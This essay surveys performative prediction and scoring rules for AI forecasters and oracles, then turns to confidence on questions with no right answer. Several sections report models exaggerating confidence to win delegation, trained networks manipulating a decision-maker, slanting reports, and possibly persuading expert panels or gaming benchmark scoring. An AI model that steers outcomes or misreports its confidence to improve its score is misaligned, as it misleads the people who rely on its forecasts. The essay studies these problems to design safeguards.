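If a newspaper reports that a bank will probably fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Researchers call this performative prediction, meaning a prediction that changes the probability of what it predicts. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such a prediction can make itself true or false.

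Suppose that when a forecaster reports a probability p, the event's true probability becomes

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.7p

A report of 50% makes the true probability 55%, so the report is wrong as soon as people read it. Only one report is still right after publication. Setting p = 0.2 + 0.7p gives p = 2/3, which is called the self-consistent report. The expected Brier loss is

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

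The first term measures how inaccurate the report is, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. The second term would be fixed if the forecaster couldn't influence the event, but here the forecaster can shrink it by making the event more predictable.

| Report | True probability after the report | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.200 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.250 |
| 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.222 |
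| 90% | 83% | 0.146 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.100 |

The forecaster gets its best score by reporting 100%, which is 10 percentage points too high. Even a report of 0%, which is 20 points too low, scores better than the self-consistent report. If the event is a bank failure, the best-scoring report makes the failure 23 points more likely than an honest report would.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this problem is general. For every strictly proper scoring rule, some situations have exactly one self-consistent report, but a different report scores better. If the world's response to forecasts is smooth and, roughly speaking, drawn at random, the best report between 0% and 100% is almost never self-consistent, because a small exaggeration reduces accuracy very little. In the example, moving the report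 up by one point from 2/3 adds only 0.000009 to the first term of the loss but takes about 0.0024 off the second.

Weaker influence causes smaller errors. For the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound says that the best report misses the true probability by at most

slope × distance of the report from 50%

where the slope is how far the true probability moves for each point of change in the report. Suppose the slope is 0.2 and the self-consistent report is 70%. A formula from Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, puts the best report at 76.7%, which makes the true probability 71.3%. The error is 5.3 points, exactly the size of the bound.

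A reader who knew the slope could correct for the exaggeration, but the direction of the error depends on how people react. Chan also considered forecasts that push the event towards 50%, for example when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay home. In that case, the best reports are too close to 50% instead of too extreme.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no questions, a designer who knows a limit on the slope can build a scoring rule that makes the error as small as desired. But the stakes under such a rule must vary enormously from one probability to another. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2, and a model trained this way might learn little about probabilities near 1/2. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In the team's simulations of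 948 randomly generated situations with five possible outcomes, the best report under the Brier score was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences.

### Forecasters with a stake in the decision

A forecaster can have a reason to lie even when it cannot influence the event. Suppose it believes that a new product has a 40% chance of selling well, and the product's owner will launch it only if the forecast is at least 50%. An honest report has an expected Brier loss of 0.24, and a report of 50% has one of 0.25. Lying therefore adds 0.01 to the expected loss, and a forecaster that values the launch at more than 0.01 of Brier loss does better by lying.

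Larger rewards for accuracy reduce the incentive to lie but can't remove it near the threshold. If the forecaster values the launch at s and the evaluator multiplies the Brier score by k, the forecaster gains by lying whenever its belief is less than √(s/k) below 50%. With s = 0.04 and no multiplier, it gains by lying at beliefs between 30% and 50%. Multiplying the score by 100 narrows that range to between 48% and 50%.

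Boutilier (2012), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, proposes paying the forecaster for what it gives up. If it values the launch at 0.04, the owner pays it an extra 0.04 whenever the launch doesn't happen. The forecaster is then indifferent to the decision and gains only from being accurate. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that guarantees honesty must cancel the forecaster's interest in this way, so the owner needs to know the size of that interest. If the true value is 0.06 and the owner pays only 0.04, the remaining 0.02 is enough to make the forecaster in the example lie.

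Partial knowledge of the forecaster's interests still limits the damage, and the owner can concentrate the rewards for accuracy near the thresholds where decisions change. Companies can often guess what a division head gains from a launch, but it is much harder to establish what an AI system values. Asking the system doesn't help if it has a reason to lie about its values too.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

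Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, try to remove the reward for influence with what they call a counterfactual oracle. An oracle here is an AI system that only answers questions. Occasionally, at random, a mechanism hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automated system later scores the answer against what happened. The rest of the time people read the answer, but the oracle gets no score. Its reward is therefore

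R = I × S

where S is a proper score, and I is 1 if the answer was hidden and 0 otherwise. The oracle can't gain by influencing readers, because it earns a score only when there are none. Its best answer is the probability of the event in a world where nobody reads the forecast.

A probability that is accurate when nobody reads it may be wrong when people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after the network predicted 6. Only a prediction of 10.5 would have matched the resulting profit. The network's error fell to zero on the predictions nobody read, but not on the ones people read.

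The design also needs many questions, because only hidden answers are scored. If the mechanism hides 1% of answers, it takes about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scores. People whose answer is hidden can't just ask a second oracle, because the first would then be predicting a world in which they read the second one's answer. The automated system must also be able to find out the correct answer. For example, if the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment even though the oracle's answer is hidden.

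*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which users see every answer, but the system chooses each one using a model of the world in which the answer is hidden. Each answer therefore still describes a world in which nobody reads it. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that this is the wrong world to ask about, because people consult an oracle to act on what they learn.

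### Forecasting each option separately

A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by making a conditional forecast for each action readers might take. Boeken and colleagues use the example of a Covid outbreak. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of an outbreak is above 50%, and an outbreak is certain without distancing but impossible with it. No single forecast can be right, because a high one leads officials to prevent the outbreak and a low one lets it happen. But the forecaster can correctly give a 100% chance of an outbreak without distancing and a 0% chance with it.

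Their October 2025 paper proves that, if we know only which factors affect which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the factor it is conditional on. Descriptions of the options therefore have to be detailed. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the example of a professor who asks for a forecast about each nearby restaurant. The forecast for a restaurant could still influence which dish the professor orders there, and so how much the professor enjoys lunch.

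Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may have no reason to report it. Suppose a treatment has a 50% chance of success, an alternative has a 25% chance, and a doctor will choose whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecasts are honest, the doctor chooses the better treatment and the expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster instead gives the better treatment only a 20% chance, the doctor chooses the alternative. Its outcome is easier to predict, so the expected loss falls to 0.1875. The doctor never tries the better treatment, so the false forecast isn't discovered. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can't guarantee correct forecasts in general when forecasts affect decisions, even if making the forecasts conditional removes their direct influence on the outcome.

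One solution is to choose at random. If the doctor picks option a with probability π_a and divides the resulting loss by π_a, the expected loss is

Σ π_a × (loss_a / π_a) = Σ loss_a

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering the decision. Reporting 20% for the better treatment now raises the forecaster's expected loss by 0.09, whichever treatment the doctor favours. However, the doctor must give every option some chance, including terrible ones, and must know exactly how large each chance is. When the doctor picks an option that had a one-in-a-thousand chance, the forecaster's loss on it is multiplied by a thousand.

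Boeken and colleagues describe two alternatives that avoid deliberately choosing bad options. In one, the forecaster's reward is the decision-maker's own benefit from the decision, plus a small proper score. The score must be small enough that the forecaster never gains by recommending a worse option because its outcome is more predictable. McCarthy's letter describes a similar solution to his weatherman problem, selling the weatherman the business and making a side bet with him about the weather. Such a reward gives the forecaster a reason to recommend the best option and report its chances correctly, but no reason to be honest about the options it advises against. It also requires the decision-maker to put a number on the benefit of every outcome. An AI forecaster rewarded this way would have a stake in outcomes, and might gain by influencing how people report their benefits.

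The other alternative removes the reward for predictability. In the example where f(p) = 0.2 + 0.7p, the evaluator would charge only for the inaccuracy term, (p − f(p))². A report of 100% then costs 0.01, while the self-consistent report costs nothing. The evaluator doesn't know f(p), but can estimate the charge from n outcomes that followed the same forecast:

(ȳ − p)² − ȳ(1 − ȳ) / (n − 1)

Here ȳ is the share of those cases in which the event happened, and the second part corrects for chance. The estimate is exactly right on average with as few as two outcomes, but a single event, such as the 2032 election, provides only one.

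### Forecasters that compete

Hudson avoids the problem by using two or more forecasters and scoring each one on how much it beats the average of the others, so the scores add up to zero. If the doctor chooses a treatment whose outcome is easier to predict, every forecaster's loss falls by the same amount, and none gains an advantage.

Suppose one forecaster again gives the better treatment a 20% chance, while its rival reports the correct 50%. The doctor believes the more favourable forecast for each treatment and so chooses the better one. The forecaster that lied has an expected loss 0.09 higher than its rival's. Hudson proves that under these rules, every equilibrium leads the doctor to the best option, with honest forecasts for that option. Hudson also proves that among rules that treat all options and outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this.

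Unlike randomising, this scheme never requires the doctor to choose a bad treatment. A doctor with 1,000 options can find the best one in about ten comparisons by repeatedly halving the options. However, the proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If they share a false belief, they all score zero and nothing reveals the mistake. The scheme also assumes that they care only about their scores. In the example, a forecaster that wants the doctor to choose the worse treatment could give it slightly more than a 50% chance. That would lower the forecaster's score by about 0.0625, so the scheme would fail if the forecaster valued the doctor's choice more than the lost score.

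### Aiming for self-consistency

Another approach is to stop rewarding the forecaster for the effects of its report. The forecaster publishes a probability, observes how often the event happens, and makes that frequency its next forecast. If a forecast of p makes the event happen with probability f(p) = 0.2 + 0.7p, a first report of 50% leads to 55%, then 58.5%, then 61%, approaching 66.7%, where the forecast is self-consistent because it equals the probability it produces. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several learning methods of this kind converge to self-consistent reports under suitable conditions, and that a prediction market's price is close to self-consistent if no trader has much influence on it.

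These methods need many similar events, and there may be several self-consistent reports. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank where forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run would each make themselves true. Repeatedly updating the forecast from 50% leads to a 10% chance of a run, while updating from 70% leads to a 90% chance. Both final forecasts would be accurate and have an expected Brier loss of 0.09, so the score does not favour the one that makes a run less likely.

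Heitzig argues that a capable system could exploit this freedom to choose between self-consistent answers. He proposes that the oracle report a range set by a fixed rule. Under certain assumptions about how people react, one end of the range is the event's probability if the oracle doesn't answer, and the other is the self-consistent probability that repeated updating would reach. In the earlier example, if the event has a 50% chance without an answer, the range would be 50% to 66.7%. An oracle that follows the rule has nothing to choose, but readers get a less precise answer. Proper scoring rules for ranges are also hard to construct, so the evaluator needs another way to make the oracle report the range that the rule specifies.

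LawZero's Scientist AI is meant to be trained in a way that gives it no incentive to influence outcomes. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training on a fixed set of data, without feedback from what happens after people read the system's predictions. They contrast this with training on human feedback, which rewards answers for their effect on evaluators. They prove that their training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm through coordinated errors, given assumptions about how training works and how rare such predictors are. They argue for the rarity assumption but don't prove it, and the result doesn't cover honest mistakes. The paper specifies how the system should label its data but doesn't give a complete method for doing it.

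### What trained models have done

The results on scoring rules show which reports earn the best scores, but a trained model may not learn to give them. Training on past events gives it no practice at influencing outcomes, because those outcomes are already fixed. Hudson lists ways it could learn to do so anyway. For example, it might search for the prediction with the highest expected score, or developers might keep whichever of many models had the best record. A model trained only on the past might also start to use its influence once it knows people act on its forecasts.

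Hudson tested the incentive by training small neural networks to forecast the results of eight possible actions. Training rewarded each network for the full effect of its forecasts, including their effect on a simulated decision-maker's choice. Without a safeguard, forecasts for the chosen action became more accurate, but accuracy across all eight actions rose early and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scores, both accuracy and results kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it. The experiment is good evidence that training can produce manipulation when it rewards manipulation, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training does so.

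Experiments with language models have mostly tested what happens when the model has a stake in the outcome. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), a model knew its true chance of getting each task right and could report higher confidence to persuade a user to delegate the task. Where theory predicted that it would always exaggerate a low chance, it did so 72% of the time. Much of the shortfall is explained by the model underestimating how likely the user was to delegate. On average, it estimated a 68% chance that the user would delegate after a confident report, when the user was certain to do so. A model that predicted users' behaviour better might therefore exaggerate more.

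Models also respond more to incentives that the prompt states explicitly. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) let models choose between truthful and distorted reports. When a table showed the expected reward for each report, they nearly always chose suppression if the rule rewarded it and the truth if the rule rewarded honesty. When they had only a description of the rule, they chose the truth much less often, apparently because they failed to work out which report had the highest expected reward.

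*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested eight models as advisers whose preferences differed from those of the person they advised. When told how many vague categories of message the theory called for, the strongest model worked out the exact categories in 84% to 99% of its messages. But the models did not tend to use this skill to mislead. Honesty was also the more advantageous choice in that experiment, so the results don't show what the models would do when vagueness would benefit them more.

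These experiments show that models can slant their reports when a prompt gives them a reason to, which is closer to the problem of a forecaster caring about the outcome than to the problem of a forecaster affecting it. None of the experiments found a language model changing a real event to improve its forecasting record.

### When a panel settles the question

A model's forecast can't change whether a proof is sound. But if nobody can check the proof conclusively and a panel of experts decides, the forecast is scored against their verdict, which the model may be able to influence.

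Suppose the panel sees the model's stated confidence p and accepts the proof with probability 0.2 + 0.7p. Suppose also that the model assigns a 5% probability to the proof being sound. If it reports 5%, the panel accepts the proof 23.5% of the time, and the model's expected Brier loss against the panel's verdict is 0.214. If it reports 100%, the panel accepts the proof 90% of the time, and the expected loss falls to 0.1. The evaluator sees a confident forecaster with a good record. An evaluation simulator would only predict the panel's verdict, but this model also influences it, and could do so through its arguments and choice of evidence as well as the number it reports.

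The remedies work less well here. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that someone can judge the outcome objectively, and the counterfactual oracle needs a scoring system that it can't manipulate. If the model's score depends on what the panel decides after reading its report, a self-consistent forecast matches how often the panel accepts the proof, even if the proof is flawed. Several panels could read the same report and provide the repeated outcomes that Boeken and colleagues' method needs, but this too would only make the model accurate about the decisions of panels influenced by its report.

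Competition can even reward persuasion. Suppose a panel is equally likely to accept or reject a claim, and one of two models makes an argument that raises the chance of acceptance to 80%. If that model reports 80% and its rival reports 50% because it did not predict the argument, the persuasive model's expected loss is 0.09 lower than its rival's. The rival could have achieved the same loss by predicting the argument's effect, but information about whether the claim was true would not have helped either model.

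An evaluator can hide the model's confidence and arguments from the expert panel so that they don't directly influence its judgment. But the experts may not be able to judge the proof without the model's help. If they consult another copy of the model, that copy influences their judgment instead. A similar problem arises when an oracle's answer is hidden and people ask a second oracle.

The evaluator could instead ignore panels and score only a random sample of questions that a computer or a later experiment can settle. This removes the reward for persuading a panel, but a model with a stake in the decision may still lie about the rest. In the product example, the penalty for lying was 0.01 because the forecast was certain to be scored. If the forecast had a one in a hundred chance of being scored, the expected penalty would be 0.0001, unless the evaluator made each score count a hundred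 times as much. If the model can tell that nobody will score a question, it expects no penalty for lying about it.

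## What should confidence mean when a question may have no right answer?

Scoring rules require every question to have a right answer, even if nobody will ever learn it, but some questions may have none. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that a man is rich, and everyone knows exactly what he earns, owns and owes. If he is a borderline case, no further fact about his finances could show whether 50% was too high or too low.

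Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, distinguishes indeterminate questions, which have no right answer, from questions that have an answer nobody can check. The physicists Lorentz and Einstein agreed that no experiment could show whether two distant events happened at the same absolute time, but Lorentz thought there was still a fact about it and Einstein did not.

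### Which questions have answers?

One way to classify a question is to ask what information would settle it.

| Question | What would settle it | Does it have a right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the digit of pi at position 10^1000 even? | More computing than anyone will ever have | Yes |
| Did it rain in Bruges on 1 May 1435? | A weather diary, if anyone had kept one | Yes |
| Would a coin that nobody tossed have landed heads? | Perhaps nothing | Disputed |
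| Is Joe rich, given all his finances? | Nothing, unless people agree on a stricter meaning of "rich" | Disputed |
| Is Paris bigger than Madrid? | Asking what "bigger" means | Yes, once the question is clear |
| Is it wrong to eat meat? | People disagree about what could | Disputed |

The questions about pi and the weather in Bruges have right answers, but we can't reach them. The definition of pi fixes every digit, and the weather in Bruges is a matter of fact. The question about Paris needs clarification rather than more evidence, because Madrid has more people within its city limits but greater Paris has more than greater Madrid. Some of the conjectures that Khaitan and colleagues excluded had a similar fault.

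Counterfactuals are harder to classify. Field mentions an old puzzle: if the French composer Bizet and the Italian composer Verdi had been compatriots, would both have been French or both Italian? There seems to be no fact about this. Santorio and Williams (2022) say in *Indeterminacy and Triviality* that, on many theories, even "if I roll a fair die, it will land even" is indeterminate.

There is a simple argument that every question has an answer. Field calls it Williamson's puzzle, after the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Either Joe is rich or he isn't. If he is, it is a fact that he is, and if he isn't, it is a fact that he isn't. So there must be a fact about whether Joe is rich, even if nobody can know it. Williamson accepts this conclusion, which implies that a single cent can separate the rich from everyone else. Field accepts that Joe is either rich or not, but denies that there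 must be a determinate fact about which. He points out that the same argument would prove that there is an objective fact about whether chocolate or coffee ice cream is better.

Philosophers disagree about these questions. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, surveyed 1,785 philosophers, 23% of those they invited. Respondents could choose more than one view. On vagueness, 24% accepted or leaned towards a view like Williamson's, that borderline cases have unknown answers, while 52% traced vagueness to language and 21% to the world itself.

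On ethics, 62% of the philosophers surveyed accepted or leaned towards moral realism, roughly the view that there are objective moral facts, and 26% towards anti-realism. Neither view settles whether a particular moral question has an answer. A realist can hold that the moral facts leave some questions without an answer, and Williams, in *Indeterminate Oughts*, distinguishes cases where people don't know what they ought to do from cases where what they ought to do is indeterminate. Some anti-realists think that all claims of moral wrongness are false, which would give the question about meat an answer. On aesthetic value, 44% chose "objective" and 41% "subjective", so philosophers are about evenly split on whether one novel could be objectively greater than another.

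The continuum hypothesis, in mathematics, is also a disputed case. It concerns the size of the set of real numbers, and the usual axioms of set theory are compatible with many sizes. Field finds it far more plausible that the concept of a set is too imprecise to settle the question than that there is an answer nobody will know. If he is right, no model could give a correct probability for the hypothesis, however good it was at mathematics.

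### Three ways to assign confidence

Philosophers also disagree about how confident anyone should be in a claim they know is indeterminate. Field proposes low confidence in both the claim and its negation. Suppose Joe is a borderline case of being rich, and Sam is secretive about money. There is a 30% chance that Sam is clearly rich, a 50% chance that he is clearly not, and a 20% chance that he has exactly as much as Joe. Field's confidence in a claim is the probability that it is determinately true, so he would give 30% to "Sam is rich" and 50% to "Sam is not rich". The remaining 20% is the probability that there is no fact about whether Sam is rich. For Joe, both figures are zero, though Field is still certain that Joe is either rich or not.

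Sam's figures fail the negation check because they sum to only 80%. But the failure doesn't guarantee anyone a profit if bets on borderline cases pay nothing. A gambler who bought a ticket on each claim, for a total of 80 cents, would collect $1 if Sam's case is clear but lose the 80 cents if it is borderline. An evaluator who penalised every failed negation check would therefore penalise a model for following Field's proposal.

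A second approach keeps ordinary probabilities. In *Degree supervaluational logic* (2010), the philosopher J. Robert G. Williams works out a version based on "sharpenings", which are acceptable ways of making a vague word precise. If half of the acceptable cut-offs for "rich" would count Joe as rich, the claim that he is rich is determinate to degree 0.5, and confidence in it should be 50%. Someone who agrees with Williamson could also say 50%, but would mean that Joe has an even chance of being above a hidden cut-off.

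A third approach uses several probabilities at once. *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams, 2014) models this with a probability for each sharpening, which is a way of making a vague term like "rich" precise. Joe is certainly rich on some sharpenings and certainly not on others, so the set of probabilities contains only 0% and 100%.

| Claim | Ordinary probabilities | Field | One probability per sharpening |
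|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin will land heads | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The distant digit of pi is even | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Joe is rich | 50% | 0% | 0% and 100% |
| Sam is rich | 40% | 30% | 30% and 50% |

The last two columns are more similar than they look. Field notes that one could write his two figures for Sam as a range, from 30% (his confidence that Sam is rich) to 50% (100% minus his confidence that Sam is not). The sharpenings give the same two numbers, and the difference is in how to interpret them. Santorio and Williams interpret Field as recommending the lowest possible confidence in a claim known to be indeterminate, whereas a range more commonly means that a person is undecided among the values in it.

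Santorio and Williams think Field's proposal is implausible as a general rule. Some philosophers believe the future is open, so that it is indeterminate now whether you will catch this afternoon's train. If they are right, the proposal implies that you should have zero confidence that you will catch it and zero confidence that you will miss it. Nearly every forecast in a tournament would also have to be 0%. Field's proposal can therefore be used for forecasting only if future events count as determinate, as the first row of the table assumes.

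However, they also show that it is surprisingly hard to avoid his conclusion. Suppose that anyone who is certain of a claim should also be certain that it is determinate. If you learned for certain that Joe is rich, you would then have to be certain that he is determinately rich, so

P(determinately rich | rich) = 1

The ordinary rules of probability require "Joe is determinately rich" to be at least as probable as "Joe is rich". If you know that Joe is a borderline case, the probability that he is determinately rich is zero, so the probability that he is rich is also zero. Anyone who wants to say 50% instead has to reject one of these steps, for example by denying that people can learn a vague claim for certain. Santorio and Williams find none of the options easy to accept.

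### Why 50% is ambiguous

Under the second approach, the coin, the digit of pi and Joe all get 50%, but for different reasons. The coin's 50% comes from chance, and the toss will settle it. The 50% for pi comes from ignorance, which more computing would reduce. For Joe, neither waiting nor research will help, so someone who needs an answer has to choose a cutoff.

Whether a question has no determinate answer or merely an unknown one can change what a person should do. Williams borrows a thought experiment in which a machine alters Alpha so much that it is indeterminate whether the person who comes out, Omega, is still Alpha. Alpha cares only about himself, and he can pay $100 now so that Omega will receive thousands. Williams assigns paying a value of 100 if Omega is Alpha and −100 if not, and refusing a value of 10 if Omega is Alpha and −90 if not. If the machine instead had a 50% chance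 of replacing Alpha with somebody else, paying would be worth 0 on average and refusing −40, so Alpha should pay. In the indeterminate case, paying is better if we count Omega as Alpha and refusing is better if we don't, and Williams proposes choosing at random instead of averaging. He aims to show how this could be rational, not that it is the only rational response.

A range such as "30% to 50%" can be ambiguous too. It could mean that the question is partly indeterminate, or it could mean that the evidence is thin, since some philosophers use ranges when evidence is poor, as with the state of the economy in a few years. *Vagueness and imprecise credence* suggests another possibility, that a person doesn't hold a set of probabilities at all and the word "credence" is itself vague.

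It can be right to have exactly 50% confidence in an indeterminate claim. Williams imagines a word, "hails", that means either "heads" or "tails", with no fact about which. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing hails on either meaning, so nobody needs to settle the meaning before betting.

### Political claims mixed with mathematics

Canavan and colleagues also ran a test in which some claims had no objective answer. They mixed solutions to school mathematics problems with liberal and conservative claims about how things ought to be, such as how the law should treat gun ownership. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite the political claims so that nobody could objectively mark them right or wrong. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones, and middling scores to the political claims.

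The team measured how much of the variation in all the scores came from within the mathematics:

relative confidence = ½ Var(maths) / Var(equal mixture of maths and politics)

Relative confidence is 50% if the political and mathematical scores have the same distribution, and approaches 100% if the political scores cluster tightly around the average of the mathematical scores. Some methods separated correct from incorrect solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but no unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached a relative confidence of 60%. If both sets of scores had the same average, a relative confidence below 60% would mean that the political scores were spread more than four fifths as widely as the mathematical ones.

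The methods failed in different ways. Bootstrapped prompting, in which a model repeatedly relabels its own examples, scored the mathematical claims well but gave equally decisive scores to the political ones. Contrast-consistent search mostly separated the two datasets from each other. A supervised probe did much better after the team trained it to score political claims at 0.5, but it may have learned only to recognise political text. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of claim are unrealistically different.

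A moral realist could also dispute the desired result, since they could think that some of the political claims are true and that a well-informed model should be confident about them. A middling score also can't distinguish ignorance from indeterminacy, because each method scored a claim by the difference between its support for "yes" and its support for "no". That difference is zero if both get 50%, and also if both get 0%, as Field recommends for indeterminate claims. Contrast-consistent search even discourages Field's answer, because its loss is four times as high when the probe gives 0 to both statements in a pair as when it gives 0.5 to both.

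### Unknowable questions that have answers

The 50 "unknowable" questions in *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) test only ignorance. One asks for the colour of a kiosk on a particular Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026. Anyone who walked past that day could have answered it, and the researchers checked the answers against primary sources.

Each question had four options, and the prompt told models that 25% meant a random guess. The fifteen models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, usually gave 25% as their confidence, but they were right more often than that. Even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had the worst calibration overall, was slightly underconfident on these questions. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 28% right, close to chance. The models may have had knowledge that their confidence estimates didn't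 reflect, or some options may have been more plausible than others.

This is mildly encouraging, since the models' confidence reflected their lack of facts. But it doesn't show that they can identify a question with no answer. A model would presumably also report 25% if the kiosk were a shade between green and blue, so that none of the four colours was correct, and the format gave it no other way to express that.

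### A two-part report

A better report would contain two probabilities: d, the chance that the question has a right answer, and c, the chance that the claim is true if it does. These determine the three possibilities in Field's account:

P(determinately true) = d × c
P(determinately false) = d × (1 − c)
P(no right answer) = 1 − d

For Sam, d is 80% and c is 37.5%, which reproduces the original 30%, 50% and 20%. For the coin, d is 100% and c is 50%. For Joe, d is close to zero and c hardly matters. Suppose a model is asked whether eating meat is wrong. It assigns a 60% chance to the question having a right answer and, if it does, a 90% chance to that answer being yes. Reporting only the product, 54%, would make the model look almost undecided about meat, when most of its doubt is about whether the moral question has a right answer.

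Two numbers are still not enough to distinguish chance from ignorance, since a model would report the same two for the coin toss and the digit of pi. The model could add what would change its estimate, such as seeing the coin land or using a larger computer to calculate the digit. If a question is unclear, the model could answer each reading separately. Asked whether Madrid or Paris is bigger, it could answer Madrid for the population within the city limits and Paris for the population of the whole urban area.

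The same problem can arise for the first number. Some people are borderline rich, and others may be borderline cases of being borderline rich, so it may be indeterminate whether the question about them has an answer. Field's theory allows for this by letting the three figures sum to less than 100%. In practice, a reader would still learn much more from a rough value of d than from a bare 50%.

### Claiming indeterminacy to avoid a score

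A model could call any difficult question indeterminate to avoid being marked wrong. This would improve its score if evaluators dropped such questions from its record. ffrench-Constant and colleagues faced a similar problem with refusals and counted each one as a random answer with 25% confidence, which gives refusing an expected Brier loss of 0.1875.

Under that rule, models can no longer refuse without penalty, but they still have a reason to refuse. A model whose best answer has a 50% chance of being right has an expected loss of 0.25 if it answers and reports that confidence, so refusing would improve its score. There is no sign that the models exploited this, and in most refusals the model declined to reproduce words from copyrighted books. The weakness arises because the benchmark scores only the confidence in the chosen answer.

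An evaluator could instead ask for probabilities of "yes", "no" and "no right answer", and add up the squared errors of all three. Suppose a model believes these probabilities are 50%, 40% and 10%. An honest report has an expected loss of

1 − (0.5² + 0.4² + 0.1²) = 0.58

If the model assigns probability 1 to there being no right answer, its loss is 2 whenever there is one. The chance that there is one is 0.9, so the expected loss is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The scoring rule is proper, so a model can't lower its expected loss by exaggerating the chance that there is no right answer.

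But the evaluator needs test questions that are known to have no right answer. Underspecified questions are easy to write, and people who know all the relevant facts can help identify borderline cases. For moral questions, the evaluator would have to take a side in the philosophical dispute over whether they have right answers. Scoring a model against the majority view among philosophers would train it to predict what philosophers think, as an evaluation simulator would.

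When people can't check the answer to a question, they also can't score a model's claim that it has no right answer, but they can sometimes check the model's reasons. A model that calls a question underspecified should be able to give two reasonable readings with different answers. A model that calls Joe a borderline case of being rich should be able to describe people who are clearly rich and people who are clearly not, and explain why Joe falls between them. A model that is only avoiding a hard conjecture would have difficulty giving such reasons.

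### When the model's concepts differ from ours

A question can also lack an answer because the people asking it don't have the right concepts. Before Newton, people called one thing "heavier than" another without distinguishing mass from weight. Field argues that their phrase partly stood for each and didn't determinately stand for either. A 10-kilogram rock on the Moon has twice the mass of a 5-kilogram rock on Earth but only about a third of the weight. In the older sense of the word, there is no fact about which rock is heavier.

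A modern physicist could know everything about both rocks and still have no good way to answer with a single probability. Saying 50% would suggest that the physicist lacked information. A two-part report would show that the question has no single answer, and the physicist could then explain the two readings. An AI system that had discovered a distinction unknown to people might be in the same position with our questions, but it might have to teach us a new concept before it could explain the readings. Field thinks this could happen to current science, since Einstein later showed that "mass" was also ambiguous.

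Some mismatches are harmless, as in Field's example of an imaginary community that invented complex numbers independently and has its own symbols for the two square roots of −1. Nothing in mathematics determines which of their symbols means our i, because the two roots behave identically. Even complete access to the community's thoughts might not reveal a correct translation, but their ordinary theorems are true under either translation.

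A mismatch matters when the possible translations of a question give different answers, and questions people can check may not reveal it. Before Newton, people compared objects almost entirely at the Earth's surface, where mass and weight nearly always agree. If one model had judged heaviness by mass and another by weight, both could have been right on every question people checked. Yet they could have disagreed, each with complete confidence, about whether a rock on the Moon was heavier than one on Earth, and nobody at the time could have explained why.
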